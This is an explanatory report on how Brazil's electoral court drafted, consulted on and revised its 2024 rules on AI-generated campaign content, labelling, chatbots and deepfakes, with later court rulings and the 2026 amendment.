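# How Brazil's electoral court drafted its 2024 rules on AI in election campaigns (TSE Resolution 23.732/2024)

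## The court's power to make election rules, and the first draft

On 27 February 2024 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), adopted Resolution 23.732/2024, which added provisions on artificial intelligence to the country's standing rules on election campaigning. The court published the final text on 4 March in its official gazette, the *Diário da Justiça Eletrônico do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* (2024). The resolution requires campaigns to label AI-generated material, bans them from using deepfakes (digitally faked audio or video of a person), and gives social networks and other platforms new duties to limit the spread of false content about the election.

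### Why a court writes the rules

Judges run Brazil's elections. The electoral courts, a branch of the judiciary dating from 1932, organise the vote, register parties and candidates, settle disputes and issue election rules within the limits of the law (Gonet Branco, 2024). The TSE is the highest of these courts, and three of its seven judges also sit on the Supreme Federal Court, the country's constitutional court.

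The rules are issued as resolutions, most of which are standing texts that the TSE amends before each election. Resolution 23.610/2019 covers election propaganda, the Brazilian legal term for campaign advertising and other messages meant to win votes. The term does not imply falsehood. The 2024 amendment was one of a package of twelve drafts. According to the TSE's accompanying slides, *Instruções para as Eleições 2024* (2024), eight drafts changed standing resolutions, three applied only to the 2024 elections, and one was a new standing resolution on electoral offences. Because the AI clauses went into a standing resolution, they would stay in force after 2024 unless the court changed them.

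The TSE cited three legal bases for the amendment. Article 23 of the Electoral Code gives it a general power to issue instructions for carrying out the Code. Article 57-J of Law 9.504/1997, the main elections statute, tells it to regulate online campaigning in line with the technology available at each election. That is the closest thing to a mandate on AI, but it covers only the internet, and the court meant its AI clauses to reach print, radio and television as well. For those it had to lean on the third basis, Article 105 of the same law, which comes with conditions:

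- The TSE must issue its rules by 5 March of the election year. Only resolutions published by that date apply to the next election.

- It must first hear representatives of the political parties in a public hearing.

- The rules may only carry out the statute. They may not restrict rights or set penalties other than those in the law.

The court met the deadline by one day. The condition on rights and penalties was harder to meet, and it shaped the first draft.

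The TSE has also limited its own power to change its standing rules. Its Resolution 23.472/2016 allows changes on six grounds: a finding by the TSE or the Supreme Court that a clause is unlawful; a Supreme Court ruling on the constitutionality of a statute; a new statute or constitutional amendment; better practice and technical progress in election equipment, materials and services; a shift in either court's case law; and the correction of slips. None of these obviously covers a new campaign technology. There was no new AI statute to apply, and the ground about technical progress more naturally refers to voting machines than to campaign videos. Cármen Lúcia, the judge in charge of the drafting, quoted the whole list in her vote without saying which ground supported the AI clauses, and anyone drafting a similar rule would be safer naming one.

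### Acting before Congress

The court was moving quickly because Brazilians would elect mayors and councillors in more than 5,500 municipalities on 6 October 2024, with runoffs on 27 October. O Jacaré (2024), a news site, reported in January that AI was among the most sensitive subjects in the drafts, and that one aim was to stop the use of faked images and voices to attribute false statements to candidates and election officials. A report by the state news agency Agência Brasil, republished by MundoCoop, attributed the court's decision to act to Congress's inaction, and gave AI as an example of a subject that had not been a concern at the previous election. Shortly before the campaign began, Itabira Online noted that Brazil had no general law on AI or on the use of social networks.

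Cármen Lúcia's report and vote cite no deepfakes from the 2022 elections or from 2023. Judging by those documents, the court was acting on a risk it foresaw and had no past cases to work from, which may partly explain why the first draft was so broad.

Congress had left a gap in the law, which raised the question of whether a court could fill it. Observatorio Legislativo CELE's *Judicial activism or democratic safeguard?* describes the conventional view that TSE resolutions should not make new law because they come from a judicial body. That objection had already been tested in the Supreme Court. The TSE issued Resolution 23.714/2022 against election disinformation on 20 October 2022, between the two rounds of the presidential election, and the Prosecutor-General challenged it there the next day.

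Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Office of the Prosecutor-General v. TSE Resolution No. 23.714/2022* (2025) summarises the case. The Prosecutor-General's office (Procuradoria-Geral da República) argued that the TSE had invented prohibitions, fines and procedures that only a statute could create. The resolution let the court suspend social media profiles, and it let the TSE's president extend a removal order to identical content elsewhere without a new decision by the full bench. The office also complained that the resolution barred prosecutors from starting actions to protect the election. The TSE replied that it was putting existing law into practice, and that the measures were needed because online violations were fast and organised.

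The Supreme Court sided with the TSE twice. Its first decision came days before the runoff. The federal prosecution service (MPF) quotes a passage in which the court said the electoral authority deserved some room for regulatory experimentation against a complex problem. In the final ruling, on 19 December 2023, Edson Fachin, the justice who led the case, acknowledged that Congress was considering bills on fake news. But he reasoned that bills Congress had not yet voted on were not law, and that the electoral courts could not wait for them while an election was under threat. He rejected the censorship claim because the TSE's control came after publication and lasted only for the electoral period.

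André Mendonça dissented in part. He would have struck down the articles on suspending accounts and on restricting whole platforms, because both cut off lawful future speech to prevent unlawful speech. He also raised a broader concern that bears directly on the AI rules: if the TSE's discretion to define fake news was as broad as the resolution implied, it could make bills such as No. 2630/2020, on disinformation and platforms, largely unnecessary. He wrote that making such broad rules was mainly Congress's job.

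The ruling strongly, though not completely, supported the TSE's power to make the 2024 rules. It concerned false statements about elections, not AI labels. Fachin's argument also relied heavily on urgency, whereas in January 2024 the TSE was amending a permanent rule nine months before the vote. In the 2024 text's favor, the TSE held a public hearing on it and met the March deadline, whereas it had issued the 2022 resolution in the middle of an election. The ruling is also a weaker outside check on the TSE than it appears, because Alexandre de Moraes, the TSE's president at the time, wrote a concurring opinion, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression.

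Congress can't easily veto the TSE's rules either. In a thesis, Oliveira (2024) notes that the Supreme Court lets Congress suspend acts of the executive by legislative decree, but did not take the same view in ADC 33, a case about a decree that had suspended a TSE resolution. Oliveira finds the Supreme Court's reasons weak. To change a TSE rule, Congress currently has to pass a statute or put political pressure on the TSE. In June 2024, *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo*, a study from the Instituto Sivis, recommended either a constitutional challenge or a legislative push to have the AI resolution revoked after the elections.

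### Who did the drafting

Moraes gave the work to Cármen Lúcia, then the TSE's vice-president, by Ordinance 729/2023. She was to lead the studies for the 2024 rules, prepare the texts and act as rapporteur, the judge who proposes a decision to the full court. A second order from the presidency, Ordinance 993/2023, set up a working group with members from nine units:

- Cármen Lúcia's own office

- the General Secretariat of the Presidency

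- the Consultative Advisory Office

- the Electoral Management Advisory Office

- the office that examines campaign and party accounts

- the Judicial Secretariat

- the office for the electronic case system

- the Information Technology Secretariat

- the Secretariat for Information and Knowledge Management

All nine offices are internal, and most deal with procedure, accounts or records. Judging by their names, none specialises in platforms or synthetic media. Cármen Lúcia's vote mentions specialists in digital technology only among the people whose suggestions she partly accepted. A group like this is well suited to fitting a new clause into an existing resolution, but less suited to foreseeing which campaign design work a phrase such as "digital technologies" will cover.

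Observatorio Legislativo CELE describes this arrangement as the TSE's usual practice, in which the vice-president's office runs the process and the court publishes drafts before it votes. The TSE did much the same two years later, releasing proposals, taking comments and holding hearings before it amended Resolution 23.610/2019 again (ARTIGO 19, 2026). For the 2024 round, the TSE gave notice on 19 December, the day of the Supreme Court's ruling, that it would publish the drafts on 4 January and hold hearings later that month (*Diário da Justiça Eletrônico do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral*, 2023).

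### The AI clauses of the public draft

The best record of the draft is the TSE's *Análise de Contribuições*, a table that sets the consulted text beside the suggestions received and the rapporteur's decision on each. Its first column carries the opening of Article 9-B and that article's §3. For Article 9-B §§1 and 2 and for Article 9-C, the wording survives only in the suggestions, because contributors copied out the clause and changed a few words. What those copies have in common gives a reconstruction that is unlikely to be far off. In close paraphrase, the clauses ran as follows:

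- Article 9-B, opening: election propaganda of any kind that uses content fabricated or manipulated, wholly or in part, by digital technologies, AI included, to create, replace, omit, merge, change the speed of or superimpose images or sounds must carry explicit and prominent information that the content is fabricated or manipulated and which technology the maker used. A breach falls under Article 323 §1 of the Electoral Code, without ruling out other measures if the content is unlawful.

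- Article 9-B §1 (reconstructed): fabrication or manipulation means creating or editing synthetic content beyond adjustments meant to improve the quality of image or sound.

- Article 9-B §2 (reconstructed): propaganda of any kind may not use fabricated or manipulated content of facts known to be untrue, or gravely out of context, that could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process. The ban extends to boosting, which means paying a platform to show content to more people.

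- Article 9-B §3: after notification that boosted content of the kind in §2 is unlawful, the platform responsible for its circulation takes steps to investigate it and make it unavailable.

- Article 9-C (reconstructed): a platform that carries electoral content is responsible for adopting and publicising measures to prevent or reduce the circulation of unlawful content that affects the integrity of the electoral process. These include effective notification mechanisms, a complaints channel, and corrective and preventive action.

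A companion clause, Article 3-C, extended the labelling duty to political content from before the official campaign period.

The label requirement covered manipulation by any digital means, with or without AI. This avoided arguments about whether a given tool counts as AI, and it covered skilled editors who can deceive voters without any. But campaign designers routinely merge and omit images, for example by pasting a mayoral candidate next to the state governor on a flyer or cutting a passer-by out of a photograph. Since §1 excused only improvements in quality, on a plain reading such work would have needed a label naming the software. If nearly everything were labelled, voters would learn very little from the labels about the few items that mattered.

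The penalty was a more serious fault. Article 105 barred the TSE from creating a new penalty, which is probably why the drafters borrowed one from the Electoral Code. But the provision they borrowed, Article 323 §1, makes it a crime to produce, offer or sell a video with untrue content about parties or candidates, punishable by two months to a year of detention or a fine. A campaign that used AI to draw a truthful picture of a clinic it had promised to build, but forgot the notice, would have breached Article 9-B without committing that crime. In such cases, the reference to Article 323 either had no effect or extended the crime to conduct that Congress had not made criminal, which Article 105 forbids the TSE to do.

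The ban in §2 had a firmer legal basis because it drew on existing language. Resolution 23.714/2022 already prohibited spreading facts "known to be untrue or gravely out of context" that affect the integrity of the electoral process, and the Supreme Court had upheld that resolution sixteen days before the draft came out. Nonato, in *Fake News e TSE*, finds that the TSE regularly uses "facts known to be untrue" as its equivalent for fake news. Silva and Cardoso, in *Como vota, desinformado?*, place the 2024 text in a line of TSE resolutions on disinformation that starts in 2021. The draft added harm to the balance of the contest, so the ban could cover a fake aimed at one candidate even if it did not concern the voting system. But anyone who wanted a video taken down would still have had to show both that it contained a false or distorted fact and that it had the potential to cause damage.

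The draft's rules for platforms were short and left much undefined. The duty in §3 covered only boosted content, so it did not apply to a fake that spread for free in messaging groups. The clause did not specify whether notification had to come from a judge or could come from any user, and it set no time limit. Article 9-C was broader but did not define "unlawful content", and the copies of it in the TSE table contain no penalty. Article 29 §12 of the draft separately prohibited platforms from selling boosting for content with facts known to be untrue or seriously out of context that affected electoral integrity.

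The draft had no rule on chatbots that speak for a candidate and no ban on deepfakes as such, two subjects that later became prominent. A campaign could have cloned a rival's voice or faked a dead politician's endorsement of its candidate, so long as it labelled the result and conveyed nothing false as defined in §2.

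## The consultation and hearings of January 2024

The public had sixteen days to comment on the drafts, and three days of hearings followed. The TSE set out the whole timetable in its notice of 19 December 2023, about two weeks before it released the texts:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2023 | The TSE publishes the notice |
| 4 January 2024 | It releases the drafts and opens an online form for suggestions |
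| 19 January, 23:59 | The form closes |
| 22 January | The TSE posts the list of speakers |
| 23 January | Hearing on opinion polls, auditing, electoral systems and general election procedures |
| 24 January | Hearing on candidate registration, the public campaign fund and campaign accounts |
| 25 January | Hearing on election propaganda, complaints to the electoral courts and electoral offences |

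Resolution 23.472/2016 requires the TSE to release drafts at least fifteen days before a hearing. The court released them nineteen days before the first hearing and twenty-one days before the propaganda hearing. But the comment form closed six days before the propaganda hearing, and a party that wanted to comment on the whole package had to review the other drafts in the same period.

### The rules for taking part

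Individuals, companies, public bodies, political parties, regional electoral courts, and professional and academic associations all used the same form and had the same deadline. Anyone who submitted a suggestion could also use the form to ask to speak at the hearings. The TSE chose speakers based on how relevant their suggestions were to the topic and how much time was available. If several branches of one party applied, the national leadership took precedence. Speakers had five minutes each, with no extension, and could appear in person or by video. The court broadcast the hearings live on YouTube.

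The length of the session limited speakers more than the five-minute cap on each speech. The TSE expected each hearing to last up to two hours, though it could allow more. Two hours has room for at most 24 speeches, and the hearing of 25 January covered three subjects. These included campaign advertising and electoral offences, on which Atoji (2024) prepared suggestions for the watchdog Transparência Brasil. An equal split would have left about eight speakers for campaign advertising, of which AI was only one part. Most of the consultation therefore had to happen in writing.

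Article 105 of the elections law requires the TSE to hear representatives of the political parties before it issues rules, yet the notice reserved no time for them. Parties applied on the same form as everyone else and faced the same test of relevance and available time. A rejected party could have argued that the TSE had not met a legal condition for making the rules. A court could easily avoid that risk by guaranteeing each party a slot and sharing the remaining time among the other applicants.

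In the previous round, participants could still send written suggestions after the hearing. The TSE's *Audiência Pública* (2021) is a transcript of an afternoon hearing on 22 November 2021 about the rules for the 2022 elections. Larissa Almeida, the judge in the chair, told participants that they had until 23:59 the next day to send suggestions, so anyone who disagreed with a speaker could reply in writing. In 2024 the form for suggestions closed before the hearings. This gave the staff time to read the suggestions before choosing speakers, but it left no formal way to answer a proposal heard for the first time on 25 January. This mattered for the AI clauses in particular, because the court added its general ban on deepfakes after the public draft and the timetable had no second round of comments.

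### Who took part and what they wanted on AI

Band Amazonas (2024), a regional news outlet, reported that Cármen Lúcia chaired the first hearing, on 23 January, and that public institutions, private organisations, parties, academics and civil society groups proposed clearer wording, different deadlines and more detail. Alexandre Espinosa, the deputy head of the electoral prosecution service, said the service had submitted suggestions on the drafts, and he named political violence against women as one of its priorities for the year. A federal prosecutor was due to attend all three hearings. The article mentions no proposal from the prosecutors on AI.

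Much less is on record about 25 January. In the report that the TSE published with the resolution, Cármen Lúcia gives the hearing's date and says that the court heard suggestions for improving the rules. She names no speaker, party, company or association. The report and vote therefore don't show which parties the court heard, whether platforms, broadcasters or universities spoke about AI, or what they wanted.

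Two civil society groups wrote their own accounts. In *Contribuição Data Privacy Brasil Minuta Propaganda Eleitoral*, Bioni, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) write that their organisation, the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, took part in the public hearing on the 2024 rules and sent written suggestions on the propaganda draft. They mention this in passing and do not list what the group proposed at the time.

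The other group, the Instituto de Referência em Internet e Sociedade (IRIS), a research institute in Belo Horizonte, published its full submission. Rocillo and Gomes (2024), in *Fortalecendo mecanismos e comunicações digitais para uma eleição democrática*, concentrated on boosted content. Under the draft, platforms that sell boosting had to "maintain" transparency tools, and they pointed out that this did not oblige a platform without such tools to create them. They wanted every platform that sells political boosting to offer the tools, and the buyer to fill in the information: the amount, who paid, and whether the content was political. The buyer would also make two separate declarations, one on digital editing of image or sound and one on AI, with an exception for purely aesthetic improvements. They wanted AI declared separately because, they said, people often use it to produce disinformation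 and manipulate voters. Separate declarations would have partly fixed the draft's overbroad label.

Rocillo and Gomes also asked the court to delete Article 3-C, the clause on labelling before the campaign. They thought "political-electoral content" was too vague a category, and the duty too heavy for people who post about politics without a lawyer or a marketing adviser. They doubted that anyone could monitor all these users, and preferred that the electoral courts concentrate on paid content, which has more potential to spread and comes from people who know more about campaigning. Their argument about ordinary users is a good one, but the deletion would have let a party spread an unlabelled fake before the campaign through unpaid posts and messaging groups.

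On targeting, they asked only that platforms disclose which groups of the population a buyer had chosen to reach. Buyers would remain free to choose those groups. They asked for no more than this partly because the TSE has limited power to make law, a constraint that some other contributors seem to have ignored.

The TSE's published table of contributions, which omits contributors' names, includes a wider range of requests. One contributor wanted independent audits of the AI systems that campaigns use, and a requirement that campaigns get voters' informed consent before using AI to personalise messages or analyse behaviour. Another wanted to ban the use of automated tools, with or without AI, to produce negative images and audio about candidates from 1 January until election day, but to let campaigns use the tools for self-promotion. Others wanted to require the label only on AI-generated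 material, or to give it the fixed wording "edited content" instead of the name of the technology.

Several contributors noticed that Article 3-C required a notice on the content but did not say who had to put it there. They proposed giving the duty to different people: the advertiser, whoever published the content, its producers, or parties and candidates. Consultations are good at finding this kind of fault because people who might have to comply have a strong reason to ask whether a clause applies to them.

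The content of these proposals does not reliably show who wrote them. A platform would have an interest in making the advertiser responsible for the label, but IRIS also wanted the buyer of boosted content to declare the use of AI, because it thought platforms should not have to monitor everything their users post.

### The count of suggestions

A columnist in Brasil de Fato, a news site, wrote that the TSE had considered hundreds of proposals in the January hearings, many of them about AI. In the vote that the TSE published, Cármen Lúcia gives figures for the propaganda resolution as a whole:

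| Decision | Suggestions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used | 58 | 14.6% |
| Partly accepted | 96 | 24.2% |
| Rejected | 243 | 61.2% |
| Total | 397 | 100% |

On these figures, nearly two in five suggestions had some effect on the text. The figures don't show the success rate for AI proposals, because the resolution also covers live streams, personal data, campaign songs, broadcasting time and much else, and she doesn't break the figures down by subject.

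The court disagreed with contributors less than the rejections suggest. Cármen Lúcia explains that some of the suggestions the court did not adopt were already in the draft. For instance, one rejected entry under Article 3-C appears to be an unchanged copy of the draft clause. In other rejected entries, the contributor had written an explanation in the space for proposed wording, so the court had no text to adopt.

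Another difficulty is that, according to the TSE, some of the 96 partly accepted suggestions came from the court's own judges and from specialists in digital technology, while others came from contributors to the first phase of the analysis. Cármen Lúcia does not name the specialists or explain how the court chose them. We can roughly limit the effect of this mixture if we assume that judges and specialists contributed only to that group. If they wrote all 96, the court used 58 of the remaining 301 suggestions, or 19%. If they wrote hardly any, the court used close to 39% of everyone else's suggestions at least in part. The true figure lies between the two, and that range is too wide to show more than roughly how far the court listened.

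Repeated proposals may also distort the totals. Four consecutive entries in the TSE table are requests only to delete the clause on fact-checking agencies in Article 9, and the court rejected each one separately. Three accepted entries on the AI label are nearly identical requests for a legible notice at the start of the piece. If the totals count entries, they reflect how many people asked for something as well as how many different ideas the court considered.

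### The record as a tool of accountability

Cármen Lúcia cites Resolution 23.472/2016 as the basis for publishing the table, which has three columns, for the consulted text, the suggestions and her decisions. Anyone can compare a suggestion with the final resolution and see whether the wording changed in that direction, which a summary of the main themes would not have allowed.

However, the table does not identify the contributors or give reasons for individual decisions. In the vote that the TSE published, Cármen Lúcia lists general grounds for rejection: conflict with the Constitution, the law or the higher courts' case law; no technical improvement; and unsuitability for the purpose of the rules. She writes that the court had sufficient grounds for its refusals, but contributors cannot tell which ground applied to which suggestion. They therefore cannot tell whether to try again at the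 next election, since they could improve a proposal that the court considered badly drafted but would have little reason to resubmit an unlawful one unless the law changed.

The TSE's published table leaves out the reasons contributors gave for their requests. IRIS argued for deleting Article 3-C in a full paragraph, but the corresponding entry in the table consists only of the words for "deletion of provision" and "do not accept". That entry may record IRIS's request or someone else's. The court did collect such reasons, since staff complain elsewhere in the table that a contributor had merely repeated the "justification" in the wrong place.

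Even an acceptance can be hard to interpret. One accepted suggestion on Article 9-B limits the label to content generated with AI, while others keep the draft's much broader reference to digital technologies. The court could not have adopted both versions in full. Cármen Lúcia explains that the court took the idea from each suggestion it used without copying the wording, but the table does not show which idea, though a short note beside each decision would have been enough to do so.

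The TSE used the same three columns for its propaganda and electoral offences resolutions. It had kept a fuller record in 2021, when its transcript included speakers' names and reasons, so a reader can check what the court did with each person's proposal. Otávio Leite, a federal deputy, asked the court to define telemarketing, because candidates could not tell whether the ban on it covered phoning people they already knew. Leandro Reis, a lawyer, wanted the combined seats of a coalition to count towards a candidate's right to join a television debate.

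The TSE's *Contribuições SRE*, the table for the 2026 rules, improves on the 2024 version because it prints contributors' explanations alongside their proposed wording. Readers can also identify contributors that named themselves in their submissions, such as ABERT, the association of radio and television broadcasters, whose entry includes its request to speak at the hearing. But this depends on what each contributor wrote, and the contributors' reasons do not replace the court's.

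The 2026 consultation lasted twelve days (19–30 January, according to Bioni and colleagues), compared with sixteen in 2024. Bioni and colleagues criticised the text and asked for more objective criteria. One new clause would have protected individuals who pay to boost criticism of a public administration before the campaign, as long as the criticism contained no elements connected to the election. They wanted the clause removed because they thought it was too vague and could be used as a cover for early negative campaigning. IRIS (2026) also took part again, and concentrated on due process in content moderation, AI, the balance of platforms' duties and the boosting of illegal election content.

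Data Privacy Brasil used the 2026 consultation to revisit the AI clauses of 2024. Besides commenting on the clauses that the TSE had opened for discussion, Bioni and colleagues proposed changes to Article 9-B. They wanted campaign chatbots to identify themselves clearly as automated and to let the user end the conversation. AI labels would use plain language, with captions, audio description and Brazilian sign language where the medium allowed. When a platform or a court removed unlabelled material, the person responsible would immediately receive notice, the reasons and information on how to contest the removal.

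## How the labelling rule and the deepfake ban were rewritten

After the consultation, Cármen Lúcia narrowed the public draft's labelling rule, replaced the penalty, and added rules on chatbots and deepfakes. Most of these changes have a likely source in the court's table of contributions.

### The label

The public draft required a label on content made or altered with any digital technology. Article 9-B of the final text, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024), requires one only on "synthetic multimedia content" generated by AI to create, replace, omit, merge, superimpose or change the speed of images or sounds. The new phrase comes almost word for word from a suggestion that Cármen Lúcia accepted, according to the TSE's table. The final rule does not require a label from a designer who cuts a passer-by out of a photograph by hand, or from an editor who deceives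 voters without AI, though the bans discussed below may still apply to the editor.

Two new definitions in Article 37 also follow accepted suggestions closely:

- Artificial intelligence is a computer system based on logic, knowledge representation or machine learning. It uses input data to produce synthetic content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, with more or less autonomy, in pursuit of set objectives, and can influence virtual or real environments.

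- Synthetic content is an image, video, audio, text or virtual object that digital technology, including AI, has generated or significantly modified.

Leite and Azeredo (2025) object in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024* that the court did not explain what "significantly" means, which invites disputes over what needs a label. The definition of AI is also broad enough to include many automatic tools in ordinary photo editors, so the labelling rule may cover more everyday design work than the narrower wording suggests.

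The draft had only asked for "explicit and prominent" information. The final text specifies where it goes:

- In audio, at the start.

- On still images, as a visible label (watermark) and in the audio description.

- In video, in both of these ways.

- In print, on every page or face that uses the AI-generated material.

Cármen Lúcia rejected one proposal that set out a different placement for each medium and another that mentioned watermarks, yet the final text does both. An idea listed as rejected in the table may therefore still appear in the final rule.

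The duty to label now falls on the person responsible for the propaganda. Before the official campaign, Article 3-C places it on the people who create and distribute the content and on platforms, each "as applicable". This answers contributors who had asked who must comply, but leaves courts to decide how to divide the duty.

The draft exempted only improvements to image or sound quality from labelling. The final text also exempts graphic elements of a campaign's visual identity, jingles, logos, and customary marketing techniques, such as montages in which candidates and supporters seem to appear in a single photograph. One contributor had proposed exempting montages that were self-evident and caused no confusion. Cármen Lúcia partly accepted this, but the final text omits the condition about confusion, and voters could easily take a montage like the one in the court's example for a real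 meeting. Keeping that condition could have protected routine design work without exempting invented endorsements.

### Chatbots and the meaning of "accepted"

A contributor proposed that chatbots or digital avatars of candidates be allowed to talk to voters only through pre-programmed questions and answers. The proposal would also have banned chatbots that stand in for a candidate using text from large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Cármen Lúcia marked it "accept", but that label is a poor guide to the final wording of the chatbot rule.

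Article 9-B §3 instead lets campaigns use chatbots, avatars and other synthetic content to communicate with people if they label them, but bans any simulation of a conversation with the candidate or another real person. A party may therefore run a language model that answers questions about its programme, which the contributor's second sentence may well have been meant to prevent. But a scripted avatar with the candidate's face, which the contributor would have allowed, is unlawful if it simulates a conversation. The court kept the concern that voters might think they are talking to the candidate, and dropped the distinction between scripted and generated text. That was probably wise, since voters can see whose name and face the software uses but not which kind of software is replying.

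### From a ban on falsehoods to a ban on deepfakes

The draft banned manipulated content only if it conveyed false or distorted facts that could do damage. One accepted suggestion, which had no counterpart in the draft, went further. It would have banned tools that synthesise human images or sounds from all campaign video and audio. Other contributors offered the court quite different ways to handle the problem:

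| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Ban synthesised human images and sounds in campaign video and audio | Accepted |
| Allow deepfakes with a prominent warning at the start | Rejected |
| Ban the use of a living or dead person's image or voice without express authorisation | Partly accepted |
| Allow synthetic content to include third parties' data only with their express consent | Rejected |
| Ban deepfakes meant to make people believe that the person shown is real | Rejected |
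| Ban AI depictions of human features, especially of candidates, as simulacra or in realistic form | Partly accepted |
| Ban all digital manipulation except improvements in quality | Rejected |
| Require an algorithmic impact assessment before campaigns use manipulated content | Rejected |

The resulting Article 9-C §1 prohibits using synthetic audio, video or a combination of the two to harm or favour a candidacy. It covers content digitally generated or manipulated to create, replace or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. The ban applies "even with authorisation". The court thus discarded the main point of the proposal on consent and kept, at most, its reference to living and dead people.

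The deepfake ban covers manipulation by any digital means, whereas the labelling rule covers only AI. Unlike the labelling rule, the ban does not cover still images, so a fabricated photograph of an endorsement is unlawful only if it breaches the ban on falsehoods or another rule.

The impact assessment was the least practical of the alternatives. Campaigns would have had to submit it to the TSE at least 90 days before the electoral period, and the court could have demanded changes. If the electoral period is counted from the start of campaigning on 16 August, the deadline would have fallen in mid-May, before parties formally choose their candidates. The near-total ban would have outlawed routine montages, for which the draft required only a label.

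Choosing between a total ban, a warning and a consent rule was harder. A total ban is easier to apply for judges who have to decide within days, because they don't have to establish whether a statement is true or whether the signature on a consent form is genuine. People can easily crop out a warning when they repost a clip, and Leite and Azeredo doubt that warnings work anyway, because voters may ignore them as they ignore cookie notices. A consent rule protects the person depicted but does less for voters, because an ally who agrees to appear in a fake video still hasn't said the words that voters hear.

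The ban also covers harmless and even useful speech. A candidate may not clone her own voice to deliver her speech in an Indigenous language, and one who has lost his voice to illness may not restore it with software. "Fictional person" could include a cartoon mascot or an invented patient in a video about a planned clinic. There is no exception for satire, even though perhaps nobody would believe that a politician really said the absurd words in a parody. I think the court could have banned only realistic imitations of real people, with exceptions for obvious satire and for candidates who use their own image with a label. Judges would have had a little more to decide, but the ban would have covered far less speech.

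The court also changed the draft's general ban on manipulated falsehoods, which is now the opening of Article 9-C. The draft covered facts "gravely" out of context, while the final text covers facts that are "decontextualised". The court kept "gravely" elsewhere in the resolution, including in the platforms' duties. It may have wanted a stricter standard for campaigns, or it may have omitted the word by accident. The omission matters because almost every campaign clip takes something out of context, and it matters more because the court attached a penalty to the article. The ban still requires potential damage to the balance of the contest or the integrity of the process.

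### The penalty

The draft applied Article 323 of the Electoral Code, which covers untrue videos, to a missing label. The final text instead requires immediate removal of the content or suspension of the chatbot service. One contributor had proposed replacing Article 323 with removal, and Cármen Lúcia partly accepted the proposal. But Article 9-B §4 still allows an investigation under Article 9-C §2, which carries much heavier penalties.

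Under Article 9-C §2, breaching the ban on falsehoods or the ban on deepfakes constitutes abuse of political power and improper use of the media. The penalty is loss of registration or mandate, which removes a candidate from the race or an elected person from office. The authorities must also investigate responsibility under Article 323. Contributors had proposed fines, removal and criminal liability for breaches of the AI clauses, but none of the suggestions on those clauses in the TSE's table included loss of registration or mandate. The most severe penalty in the AI rules therefore appeared only after the consultation had closed.

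This could be challenged as breaking the rule in Article 105 against new penalties. The court's best defence is that the resolution creates no penalty and only identifies a new way to commit an existing offence. Complementary Law 64/1990 already lets electoral courts remove candidates for abuse of power or improper use of the media, and an interview in Correio Braziliense (2026) cites the same law as the basis for eight years of ineligibility.

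The word "constitutes" is a problem because the statute requires judges to consider how grave the circumstances are before they find abuse. Read literally, Article 9-C §2 skips that step, so a councillor who posts one labelled clone of her own voice would lose her seat. That would attach a statutory penalty to conduct the statute doesn't punish so severely, which is hard to distinguish from creating a new sanction. "Political power" is also an odd fit, since it ordinarily means the power of public office, which many challengers don't hold. The clause is defensible only if judges still assess gravity in each case, but then they can't apply the penalty automatically, as its wording implies they should.

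The court has since moved partly in that direction. In its resolution on electoral offences, the TSE (2026) classifies unlawful AI content as improper use of the media, and as abuse of political and economic power only if the circumstances justify it. The court did not make the same correction in Article 9-C §2, so the two resolutions now differ.

The fine in Article 57-D of the elections law is a lesser penalty that has proved more usable. Article 9-H allows judges to impose it as well as remove the content. This also has a legal weakness, because Article 57-D deals with anonymous speech online, and a candidate who posts a deepfake on an official profile isn't anonymous.

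### How regional courts applied the text in 2024

Leite and Azeredo searched the published case law of all the regional electoral courts for "inteligência artificial", limiting the search to decisions by full panels between 1 March and 31 December 2024. They found 310 decisions, not all of which concerned the resolution. The study discusses eight in some depth, chosen because the judges engaged with the new rules, so it can show how courts reasoned but not how often they ruled each way.

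| Court | Content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maranhão | A fake television news bulletin, in WhatsApp groups, joking that missing councillors had been found | No breach: humorous criticism without sophisticated manipulation |
| São Paulo | An Instagram video placing mayoral candidate Pablo Marçal in a prison cell | No breach: superimposed images, with no AI capable of misleading voters |
| Paraná | Photographs of a civic parade with candidates' pictures and party logos added | Breach: the images implied that the people shown supported the party |
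| Sergipe | A video with faked audio of a candidate praising a rival, in WhatsApp groups | No breach: manipulation proved, but no evidence of wide circulation |
| Maranhão | An Instagram video in which politicians "confess" to belonging to a gang | Breach: defamatory, and able to mislead in a town of about 45,000 voters |
| Maranhão | Faked audio of a prospective mayoral candidate, in an open WhatsApp group of more than 700 people | Breach: unlawful early campaigning |
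| Pernambuco | Faked statements by a councillor, on Instagram and WhatsApp | Breach: crude voice manipulation was obvious without an expert |
| Minas Gerais | A video that a lower court had treated as a deepfake | Judgment annulled: the court needed expert evidence |

The judges relied on tests that Article 9-C §1 does not contain. They asked whether the fake was convincing, whether it was funny, how far it had spread and whether it could damage the contest. In the gang case, the Maranhão court said the resolution banned facts taken "gravely" out of context, restoring a word the TSE had removed. These additions protected satire but made the law hard to predict. Faked audio in a WhatsApp group was lawful in Sergipe and unlawful in Maranhão, largely because the evidence about its audience differed.

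The Paraná case justifies the worry about the word "decontextualised". The parade was real, candidates were free to attend it, and the editing looks much like the customary montage that Article 9-B exempts from labelling. The court still found a breach of Article 9-C, because that article's ban also applies to content exempt from labelling.

Loss of mandate appears in only one of the eight accounts. A lower court in Minas Gerais ordered that a council candidate lose her mandate if she took up a seat as a substitute. It also imposed eight years of ineligibility and a fine of R$50,000 for disinformation and repeated disobedience of court orders. The regional court annulled the judgment because nobody had examined the audio. In Pernambuco, by contrast, the lower court imposed a fine of R$20,000 under Article 57-D, and the regional court saw no need for an expert.

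### The 2026 amendment and the September ruling

The court revised the AI clauses for the general elections of October 2026. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which the judges approved unanimously on 2 March, made these changes:

- The label now covers AI "or equivalent technology", which takes it part of the way back to the public draft. The amendment doesn't define the phrase.

- From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or boost new synthetic content with the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even with a label.

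- Platforms that sell political boosting must provide a field in which the advertiser declares the use of AI, much as IRIS had proposed in 2024.

- If proving manipulation would be excessively difficult for the complainant, the judge may shift the burden of proof, giving reasons. The other side must then show how and at what stages it used AI, and that the information is true.

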